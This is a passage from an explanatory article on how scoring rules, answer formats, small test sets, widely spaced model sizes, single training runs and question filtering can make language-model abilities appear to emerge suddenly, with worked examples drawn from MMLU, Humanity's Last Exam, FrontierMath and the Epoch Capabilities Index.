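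A model that lacks this skill can know many answers and still score at chance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that four models of increasing size would choose the right option on 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% of questions if the format gave them no trouble. Suppose also that they can connect an answer to its letter on 0%, 0%, 50% and 100% of questions, and guess on the rest. They would then score 25%, 25%, 40% and 65% on a lettered test. The scores stay flat and then climb steeply, even though the models' knowledge rises in equal steps.

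*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running benchmarks, reports a very similar pattern in the training of a real model, OLMo-7B-0424. Its MMLU score with letters stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its score with full text was already above chance and improving. After that point the lettered score rose past the full-text score, which levelled off. Gu and colleagues also compared 15 models on ARC Challenge. The weakest eight were close to chance with letters but above it with full text, whereas the strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full text.

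Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made the jump appear at a smaller scale by giving models from before November 2023 extra training on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. They scored the models by accuracy both before and after this training. Before the extra training, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² operations, the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the 410-million-parameter model. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 95% after it.

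The extra training may have taught the models some facts as well as the format, but the full-text version of MMLU also gave a smoother curve without any extra training. The full-text version also removed most of the apparent advantage of newer models, which had outscored older ones by about 7 percentage points on lettered MMLU for the same training compute. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote ARC Challenge and HellaSwag as lettered tests, newer models showed a similar advantage that they had not shown before. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) provides similar evidence. Across models, MMLU scores tracked the ability to compress text, which is closely related to loss, much more closely with full text than with letters.

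The jump on lettered MMLU can therefore reflect a real gain in skill and still mislead readers. The models can now use lettered lists, but a reader who takes MMLU for a test of knowledge will think they have suddenly learned law and medicine. This also helps explain why the Brier score did not remove the jump. If a model cannot connect answers to letters, the probabilities it assigns to the letters contain little information about what it knows, and no scoring rule applied to them can recover what is missing.

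Format probably does not fully explain the flat line and later rise. Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading-comprehension test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's, improved smoothly from the start while MMLU scores stayed flat. They attribute the difference to MMLU's harder questions.

Nor is full text always the fairer format. It cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", and many questions make little sense until the reader sees the choices. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the formats on eight benchmarks with 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The prompts contained no solved examples. These are three of the average scores:

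| Benchmark | Lettered | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

For nearly all the models, letters worked better for exam-style questions and full text worked better for continuing a passage. Adding up to ten solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gap between formats but often did not close it. Models that handled letters well on science questions did little better than chance with them on HellaSwag, which suggests that symbol binding depends on the task and isn't something a model either has or lacks.

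Small models can still have trouble with letters when they write out their answers. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports that early versions of MANCELLE-3B replied to lettered questions with whole paragraphs containing the correct answer, even when the prompt asked for just the letter. Its developers added training examples that taught the model to match an option to its label. If a grader had accepted only a letter, the model's knowledge would have appeared to jump between versions, though it may have changed little.

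Gu and colleagues test every model in both formats and keep the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo family, follows the same rule. This stops a weak model from scoring at chance because it cannot use letters, but it can make a scaling curve bend at the point where the better format changes. Under this rule, Llama2-7B gets 54.2% on ARC Challenge with full text and Llama2-13B gets 67.3% with letters, a gap of 13 points. On a public leaderboard that used full text for both, Gu and colleagues found scores of 53.1% and 59.4%, a gap of 6 points.

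## How do small test sets and widely spaced models hide gradual progress?

A scaling curve can also mislead when the test has too few questions or the model family has too few sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues name both as causes of apparent emergence, after the scoring rule. A model that sometimes succeeds can still score zero on a short test, and when model sizes are far apart, gradual improvement between them can look like a single jump.

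### How low a success rate can a test detect?

Suppose a model answers 0.5% of addition problems correctly. On a test of 100 problems, it has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of getting every one wrong and scoring zero, the same as a model that cannot add at all. An evaluator would need about 600 problems to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

A test's resolution is the smallest difference in true success rate that it can detect. Schaeffer and colleagues put it at one divided by the number of questions. They compare it to tossing a coin twice, after which the observed share of heads can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The next table gives the chance that each model scores exactly zero, using the same five-token answers and the same invented family of models, whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

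| Parameters | True exact-match rate | 32 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.03% | 99% | 97% | 71% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 1.8% | 55% | 16% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10 billion | 14% | 1% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The success rate rises about 55-fold from the smallest model to the second smallest, but more than half of evaluators who tested both on 32 questions would see both score zero.

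Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that GPT-3's smaller models had been in this position. To test this, they generated more of the multiplication and addition problems from their re-scoring experiment and kept the exact-match rule. All four models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. This undermines the claim that the smaller models lacked the ability. Those models still aren't useful at arithmetic, though, and the improvement is easy to see only on a logarithmic vertical axis.

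Graded scores have finer resolution than exact match on the same test. If a test has 100 answers of five tokens each, exact match produces 100 results, while edit distance is computed over 500 tokens. Some of the smoothness of a graded curve may come from this extra data.

Scores on a short test can also jump by luck. The standard error measures how much a score varies by chance, and equals √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p and n questions. Wei and colleagues list a BIG-Bench task called logical arguments as emergent, although it has only 32 questions. At a true rate of 25%, the standard error on 32 questions is 7.7 percentage points, so a model could easily score from 10% to 40%. Two models with the same true rate of 25% would differ by at least five questions, or 16 points, about one time in five. Across more than 200 tasks, some chance differences this large are very likely. Wei and colleagues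 say that the small sample may have made the logical-arguments curve noisy, and they set aside three other tasks for having too few examples.

Multiple-choice tests need many more questions because a weak model starts at the guessing level instead of zero. An evaluator needs about 7,500 questions to tell a true rate of 26% from 25% with a standard error of half a point.

### Sampling until an answer passes

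Many benchmarks consist of questions that people wrote by hand, so making them a hundred times longer is difficult. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead collected more answers to each existing question. Their method, PassUntil, has the model write an answer by random sampling, grades it, and repeats until a set number of answers have passed. The estimated success rate on that question is the number of passes divided by the number of samples, so one pass in 40,000 attempts gives 0.0025%. In practice, computing power limits the resolution. Hu and colleagues usually stopped after one or two passes, and gave up after 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 on programming problems.

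When sampling stops at the first pass, the ratio is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the rate that makes the observed result most probable, but it is too high on average. With a true rate of 1%, the average estimate over many repetitions is about 4.7%, because a lucky pass on the first attempt counts as 100%. The overestimate is proportionally larger for smaller true rates, which could make small models look better than they are. This may not have affected all of the results. The rates that Hu and colleagues report for two programming problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they took a fixed number of samples for those problems.

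At such low rates, a few easy questions can outweigh all the others. One test asked models to name a film from a row of emojis, and one of the films was *It*, a word that appears in almost any answer. Hu and colleagues removed nine of that test's 50 questions because the titles were common words. They also removed three of the 50 questions in a test of reasoning about dates.

To predict larger models, they started from much the same exact-match formula as Schaeffer and colleagues. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line against the logarithm of size N:

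log(−log(rate)) = log c − α × log N, where c and α are positive

In the invented family, −log(rate) halves with each tenfold increase in size, from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. An evaluator who can measure the first two rates can calculate the next two, but not if both initial scores are zero.

Hu and colleagues trained seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, on computer code, and seven more on a mix of code and text. They fitted the line to the six smaller models in each series and predicted the score of the largest. They did this once with the average over all questions and once with a separate line for each question, because questions differ greatly in difficulty. On one programming problem the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, while on another it only reached 0.8%. For questions with too few passes to fit a line, they used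 the loss on the correct answer as a guide.

| Test and training data | Measured | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Dates, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that software grades by running the code. In the best-known result, shown in the first row, the question-by-question method predicted a rate of 0.05987 and the measured rate was 0.05990, a relative error of 0.05%. That precision seems partly due to luck, since the method's errors in the other rows were 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The method also did worse than the simpler fit on the emoji films.

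More importantly, the success rate on the 41 remaining film questions was above zero. At 0.26%, it amounts to about one correct answer in every ten complete runs of the test, so an ordinary evaluation would nearly always have reported zero. Wei and colleagues list this task as emergent in PaLM, whose smallest version has 8 billion parameters.

The predictions covered only a small increase in scale, however. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took about 2.5 times as much computation to train. Its highest score was 6%, so the experiment does not show that the line continues through the steep part of a curve. PassUntil also works only on tests where guessing scores about zero, which excludes multiple choice. And taking more samples per question doesn't help if the 41 questions don't represent the skill well.

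### Growth that speeds up

Some curves were still not straight under finer measurement. Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must infer an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. They used 20 questions per task and up to 100,000 samples per question. On five of the tasks, the plot of log(−log(rate)) bent downwards, which means that progress sped up as models grew, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed, so the shape of the curve was unclear.

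Accelerated emergence differs from the pattern that Wei and colleagues looked for. They had classed this same group of tasks as improving smoothly. Hu and colleagues note that when scores first become visible on an ordinary plot of score against size, growth that follows the straight-line law looks much the same as growth that outpaces it.

One popular explanation of emergence is that hard tasks have many steps, all of which must succeed. Hu and colleagues proved that this cannot produce acceleration by itself. Suppose that a task has two steps and that −log(rate) starts at 4 for each. With every tenfold increase in size, it falls tenfold for the easy step and only halves for the hard one. The rate for the whole task is the product of the two, so their −log values add up:

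| Size | Easy step | Hard step | Whole task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.504 | 60% |

The total falls by a factor of 3.3, then 2.3, then 2.1. Progress slows because the easy step soon contributes little to the total, which then falls at about the hard step's rate. If both steps improved at the same rate, the total would follow the straight line exactly. The theorem assumes that each step follows the straight-line law, so it does not rule out a task whose individual steps speed up.

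Acceleration can arise if a model has more than one way to solve a problem and the better one decides the result. Suppose that, at three increasing model sizes, −log(rate) is 8, 4 and 2 for one method and 20, 2 and 0.2 for the other. The better method at each size gives 8, 2 and 0.2, which falls by a factor of 4 and then of 10. Hu and colleagues suggest that different circuits, meaning parts of the network that perform particular computations, might compete in this way. A two-circuit formula fitted their curves better than a straight line did, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two, and there were at most seven models to fit. They call their check of this idea superficial.

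The evidence for acceleration itself is moderate. These fits used averages over 20 questions and assumed that the questions in a task are about equally hard. If they aren't, the average can curve even when the results on each question follow a straight line.

### Gaps between models

Even a test that could detect any improvement, however small, would give only one point on the curve for each model. The next table uses the model sizes and training compute that Wei and colleagues list for the families in their plots, and gives the ratio between neighbouring models.

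| Family | Neighbouring sizes (billions of parameters) | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 7.1 and 280 | 39 | 43 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 7.1 and 70 | 10 | 66 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 and 175 | 13 | 14 |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 and 62 | 8 | 8 |
| PaLM (Google) | 62 and 540 | 9 | 9 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 29 and 68 | 2.3 | 5 |

On TruthfulQA, a test of answering questions truthfully, the Gopher model with 7.1 billion parameters did no better than guessing, and the one with 280 billion scored more than 20 points higher. Wei and colleagues therefore give 280 billion as the size at which truthfulness emerged. But the two sizes are more than five doublings apart. The score could have climbed by about 4 points with each doubling or stayed flat until 200 billion, and the plot would look the same. The size given for an emergent ability is that of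 the smallest tested model that succeeded, so the improvement may have started at a much smaller size.

In the invented family, which is designed to improve smoothly, a model with 1 billion parameters scores 1.8%. If the next model were 39 times as large, as in the Gopher family, it would score 27%.

LaMDA is a better test because it comes in thirteen sizes. Its arithmetic score still jumped at 68 billion parameters, so spacing can't explain that curve as easily as it can Gopher's. But the step from 29 billion to 68 billion parameters is larger than those numbers suggest. Google also trained the larger model on more than twice as much text, so training compute grew fivefold.

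Jason Wei, who led the emergence paper, accepts in a later reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that a fine enough series of models might show a smooth rise, since nobody expects one extra parameter to take a model from guessing to 90%. His main point is that the curve is flat below some size and climbs above it, so extrapolating from the flat part fails. He says forecasters can predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but cannot predict some abilities even from models with half the compute. His argument is strongest where the flat part is really flat. If small models score 0.03% and 1.8% and the test rounds both to zero, better measurement may make the extrapolation possible.

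### The dispute over the logarithmic axis

Some critics blame the plots' logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the size by the same factor. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) even includes the logarithmic scale in its description of the pattern. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) gives an example in which accuracy is exactly proportional to size apart from a fixed starting level:

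Y = 25 + 0.3X

If models with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters score 25.3%, 28% and 55%, their scores form a straight line when plotted against parameter count, but look flat and then shoot up when plotted against its logarithm. A follow-up article from Mind Matters (2023) raises this objection to Wei and colleagues' graphs, and Better Programming's *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs* makes much the same complaint.

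Wei replied by redrawing the BIG-Bench arithmetic curve with a linear horizontal axis. GPT-3's score still rises sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters, although the plot is harder to read. He also defended the logarithmic axis, arguing that developers multiply model size at each step, as with PaLM, where each model is about eight times as large as the one before.

Redrawing the plot resolves the objection for that curve, but not for every curve. In the GPT-3 developers' test of three-digit addition, the largest model scored 80.2%. A straight line from zero to that point predicts about 6% at 13 billion parameters, which is consistent with the reported score of under 10%, so accuracy on that task could have grown roughly in proportion to model size. An ordinary axis shows the gain from each extra billion parameters and a logarithmic axis shows the gain from each doubling, so the choice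 between them depends on what the reader wants to know.

A straight line on an ordinary axis also wouldn't help a forecaster who has only small models and a short test. In the Mind Matters example, accuracy rises by less than 3 points between 1 and 10 billion parameters, far less than the random variation in a score on a 32-question test.

Wei also tried a logarithmic vertical axis, but plotted the error rate instead of accuracy, because accuracy is often zero and zero has no logarithm. The curve kept its shape. This check could hardly have revealed early progress, because success rates of 0.03% and 1.8% correspond to error rates of 99.97% and 98.2%, which are almost indistinguishable on a logarithmic scale. The accuracy scores of zero may themselves result from tests with too few questions.

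### One training run per size

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a curve with eight points shows eight training runs. Random numbers set each network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Among Pythia models of the same size, emergence varied with these random numbers.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* repeats training hundreds of times to measure how widely results can vary. It trains small transformers from different random starting points, 200 per model size for addition and 250 for counting, and varies depth and width separately. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so memorising the training examples was not enough.

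At many model sizes, most runs handled the longer sums either well or badly, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from bad to good, but the average rose much more smoothly. The share of successful runs and their average score also rose gradually for the most part. When the researchers plotted one run per size, as is usual, some curves showed a sharp breakthrough and others a nearly straight climb, although the data and training settings were identical.

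Suppose, for example, that a model scores 90% if its training run succeeds and 5% if it fails, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in equal steps, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a developer who trains only one model per size sees a score of either 5% or 90% at each size. There is a 57% chance that the scores jump once from 5% to 90% and stay there, and the size at which they jump depends partly on luck. In another 41% of cases, the score falls at least once as size increases.

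Size doesn't account for the whole difference between the two models on either side of such a jump. Some of the suddenness did depend on size in the addition experiment, where highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (a measure of width). The paper interprets this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only well above this size, so someone with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

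Luck can even make larger models look worse. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Accuracy among successful runs rose throughout, so the average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the researchers instead started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They made 80 versions of the smaller model for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller models split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more. The larger models all scored around the guessing level or above. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU, but not in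 the loss on the general training text.

A score near 0% is far below what guessing would give, and the paper attributes it to models that had not relearned how to give a valid multiple-choice answer. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether models relearned the answer format. Because all the versions share most of their original training, it also doesn't show how much two full training runs of a model like PaLM would differ. PaLM's published curves don't show this either, since they cover three sizes with a single run at each.

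## How does the choice of hard tasks build a jump into a benchmark?

Even with better scoring, more questions and closely spaced models, the choice of questions can make capabilities appear to jump. Designers often choose questions because current models get them wrong, so scores start near zero even if the models know a good deal about the subject. Some of the later rise then comes from the low starting point the designers set.

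### Why designers look for questions that models fail

A benchmark can tell two models apart only if one of them passes questions that the other fails. By early 2025 the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, so even a much better model could gain only a few points. Researchers call such a test saturated. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for building a harder one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that models of very different capability get similar scores near 0% as well as near 100%. Designers prefer to start near 0% because later models will climb into the useful range, whereas a saturated test only becomes less informative.

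### How three benchmarks chose their questions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions in *TruthfulQA* so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a popular misconception. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. They tried a first set of questions on GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and dropped only those it answered correctly and consistently over several random samples, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model. The main results combine both groups.

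Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, used a stricter filter. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes and had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. A question with a written answer could go forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers then selected from those.

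Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the first three tiers by April 2025, and that work then began on a harder fourth tier. Epoch AI's page for the *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, where mathematicians finished Tier 4, describes the problems as "resistant to foreseeable AI". Epoch AI expected each participant to bring a problem that tests whether models have mastered a technique from the participant's own research. InsideHook's *30 Mathematicians Took on AI in a Battle for the Ages* reports that Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve.

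That incentive to write problems o4-mini can't solve is weaker than a rule that removes every problem it solves. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, July 2025) reported that o4-mini had the best Tier 4 score, 6.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 scored 0%. The final set therefore included a few problems that o4-mini could solve at least some of the time.

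### What filtering does to a scaling curve

Suppose a designer collects questions whose difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Ignoring luck for now, suppose also that a model solves every question below its ability and no others. The designer then removes every question that the best current model, with an ability of 0, can solve.

| Ability of the model | Score on all questions | Score after filtering |
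|---|---|---|
| −3 | 16% | 0% |
| −2 | 25% | 0% |
| −1 | 37% | 0% |
| 0 (used as the filter) | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 68% |

On the full set, each step in ability adds between 9 and 13 points. On the filtered set, four models in a row score zero and the next scores 26%, a pattern researchers call emergent. The rise is steep because many of the remaining questions are only slightly too hard for the filtering model. Where it begins depends on which model the designer used as the filter. If the designer had used the model at −2, scores would start rising two steps earlier.

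Luck can raise a model's score even when the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each question in a large pool. The designer tests the model once on every question and keeps the 80% it failed. Its recorded score on those questions is zero, but on a fresh attempt it scores about 20%. If the designer reports the zero as the starting point, the same model appears to have gained about 20 points.

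This example assumes that attempts are independent and that every question is equally hard for the model, so failing a question once doesn't make another failure more likely. At the opposite extreme, a model that always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest would score zero again on the retest. An intermediate case is a model with a 40% chance on half the questions and no chance on the other half. Its average is again 20%, but the filter removes some of the questions it can solve, so its retest score is 15%. If the designer required six failures instead of one, the retest score would be just under 2%.

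Results from FrontierMath suggest that real models' repeated attempts at a problem are far from independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the 48 problems, one of them through the web app. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so four were solved both times. If a designer had removed the six solved in the first run, the second run would have solved two of the remaining 42, or 5%. If the attempts had been independent and every problem equally likely to be solved, it would have solved about five, or 12.5%. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that most of the model's successes were on problems it could solve fairly reliably.

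In a larger retest, Phan and colleagues ran the filtering models again on the finished Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses, and they warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The scores don't cleanly measure the effect of retesting, because reviewers had refined questions after the screening, a different model graded the answers, and about a quarter of the questions were multiple-choice, where one filtering model could have answered correctly during screening. But the published scores come from the new run, so they already include the gain from a second attempt, and o1's bad luck during screening can't explain a rise from 8% to 30% on this test.

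A filter can also favour new models in a way that repeated runs do not correct. Suppose two equally good models each know a different, randomly chosen fifth of the answers in a pool. If the designer removes every question that one of them can answer, that model will score zero on every run, while the other will score 20%. On Humanity's Last Exam this advantage seems to have been small, at least at first. Grok 2 was not one of the filtering models, yet it scored 3.0%, between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models of that generation apparently failed mostly the same questions.

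The difference is clearer on TruthfulQA, where *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that two later GPT-3 models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. Those questions may simply be easier, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, and the exact model that Lin and colleagues used is no longer available to retest. Filtering questions against the largest GPT-3 could also make that model look worse than smaller GPT-3 models. Lin and colleagues did find that larger models were generally less truthful, but this was also true in other model families. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size, although neither had been used to filter the questions.

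Truthfulness is said to have emerged in the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, while its smaller version scored at the level of guessing. The questions were screened against GPT-3, not Gopher, so chance mistakes during screening cannot explain the smaller version's score. But that version may have absorbed the same misconceptions from web text as GPT-3, in which case it would tend to get the same questions wrong.

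Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. A question with a wrong official answer defeats nearly every model, so it nearly always passes the filter. If 5 questions in 100 have wrong answers and models solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, and the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set's answers, though a disagreement is not always an error. Faulty questions lower scores, so correcting them raises scores even when the models have not changed.

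### Why a narrow range of difficulty makes scores rise faster

If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, a model that becomes able to solve one of them will soon be able to solve most of them. A simple formula shows how strong this effect is. Let Φ(x) be the normal cumulative function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose that a model with ability a solves a question of difficulty d with probability Φ(a − d), and that the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Averaging over the questions gives:

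accuracy = Φ((a − m) / √(1 + s²))

The 1 under the root represents the luck in a single attempt, and s² represents the differences between questions. Accuracy is 10% when the expression in brackets is −1.28 and 90% when it is 1.28, so going from 10% to 90% takes 2.56 × √(1 + s²) units of ability. That is about 2.9 units for s = 0.5 and 8.1 units for s = 3. The next table shows the same models on a narrow test and a broad one, both with a mean difficulty of 4.

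| Ability | Narrow test (s = 0.5) | Broad test (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 26% |
| 3 | 19% | 38% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 81% | 62% |
| 6 | 96% | 74% |
| 8 | 99.98% | 90% |

If ability grows by one unit a year, the narrow test goes from 4% to 96% in four years, while the broad test goes from 26% to 74%. Someone who saw only the narrow test might think the models had barely improved before year 2 and then improved enormously, although their ability grew steadily throughout.

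Filtering questions against current models narrows the range of difficulty by removing the easiest ones. In the earlier example, removing the easier half of the questions reduces the standard deviation of difficulty from 3 to about 1.8. Designers also remove some of the hardest questions, because a question needs a known answer before anyone can grade it. A benchmark that covers a hundred subjects probably keeps a wider range than one made of research problems in mathematics.

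### Two fast-rising tests and a composite index

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath Tier 4 have both risen quickly. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the best score Phan and colleagues reported in early 2025 was 13.4%, from OpenAI's o3-mini, and by September 2026 the best reported score was 61.4%. On Tier 4, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

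The two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported in June 2026 that an update had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 48. The corrections may therefore explain some of the rise. They could account for at most about 42 of the 91 points between the two scores if Tier 4 had the same error rate as FrontierMath as a whole, but its rate may differ.

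The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models without relying on one set of questions. Epoch AI combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026 and worked out how hard each one was from models that had taken several of them. It finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model at 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5, released thirteen months earlier, so recent growth may be slightly faster.

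| Measure | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only | 13.4% (o3-mini, early 2025) | 61.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (o4-mini, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, corrected set) |
| Epoch index, best model | 142.7 (o1, early 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

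score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, so it plays the same role as s in the formula above. A narrower range makes the curve steeper.

A rough calculation suggests that steady growth in capability is enough to take Tier 4 from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in about a year. The index gives o4-mini 146.4 points, 20.6 fewer than GPT-6 Astra. For a score to rise from 6.3% to 97.6% over that distance, the slope must be about 0.31 per point. At that slope, a benchmark goes from 10% to 90% in about 14 points, which takes one year at Epoch's rate. The same calculation for Humanity's Last Exam gives 40 to 50 points, or roughly three years, if the model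 that scored 61.4% was close to the top of the index. The slower rise is consistent with the exam's much wider mix of questions. Each estimate rests on only two scores, and the index includes FrontierMath results, so the figures are compatible with smooth growth in capability but don't independently prove it.

The index has not always grown at the same pace, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around when developers began to focus on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration, although their method also detected one in 38% of simulations that had none. The speed-up came before the rises on Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4, so it helps explain why models reached the level of these tests so soon, but not why scores then climbed so steeply.

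### What the index can and cannot establish

The index can be used to compare models and to compare periods. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The scale has no natural zero, because Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a rise from 150 to 165 does not mean that a model has improved by 10%.

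Even when the index rises in a straight line, some useful abilities may not. When the index was launched, a 5-point rise roughly matched a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in tests by the research group METR. If that relationship held, task length would grow faster and faster while the index climbed steadily. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that the choice of scale for a hidden quantity such as ability is arbitrary. The S-shaped curve is also an assumption, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

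A single overall score can also hide a sudden change in one skill, which matters more for the debate about emergence. If a model suddenly learned to solve a kind of problem that appears in one of 41 benchmarks, its overall score would hardly move. Ho and colleagues show that models can be uneven across tasks. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index with four separate dimensions, including scientific knowledge and the ability to act as an agent, and found that how models compared with people varied considerably across the four.

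The inputs to the index cause further problems. Ho and colleagues use the average score on each benchmark instead of the results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence. Any flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index, including any filtering against particular models. Ho and colleagues suspect that the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models still score near zero on them and the data give little indication of where the curve will turn upwards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more benchmarks for the index in July 2026, and Epoch AI warns that such additions can shift the scores of models whose own results have not changed.

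### The case for a hard, narrow test

Hard tests are still useful. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do research-level mathematics learns little from its score on school arithmetic, and a broad average would mix the two. A narrow test is also more sensitive near its own level of difficulty. Under the formula above, when accuracy is around 50%, a gain of a tenth of a unit in ability raises the score by 3.6 points for s = 0.5 but by only 1.3 points for s = 3. This steepness makes progress look sudden, but it also lets the test separate two models of nearly equal ability.

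The designers also made limited claims. Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to probe models' tendency to repeat human misconceptions, not to measure how useful they were, so it makes sense to discard questions that do not reveal this weakness. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam are partly by design, and in early 2025 they thought models might pass 50% by the end of that year. In their view, a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with fixed answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

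A score of 97.6% on Tier 4 is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems of that kind, which almost no model could do in July 2025. It is much weaker evidence of how fast mathematical ability grew after that date, because the designers made the problems slightly too hard for the models available then.

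## Are the most impressive demonstrations the most affected?

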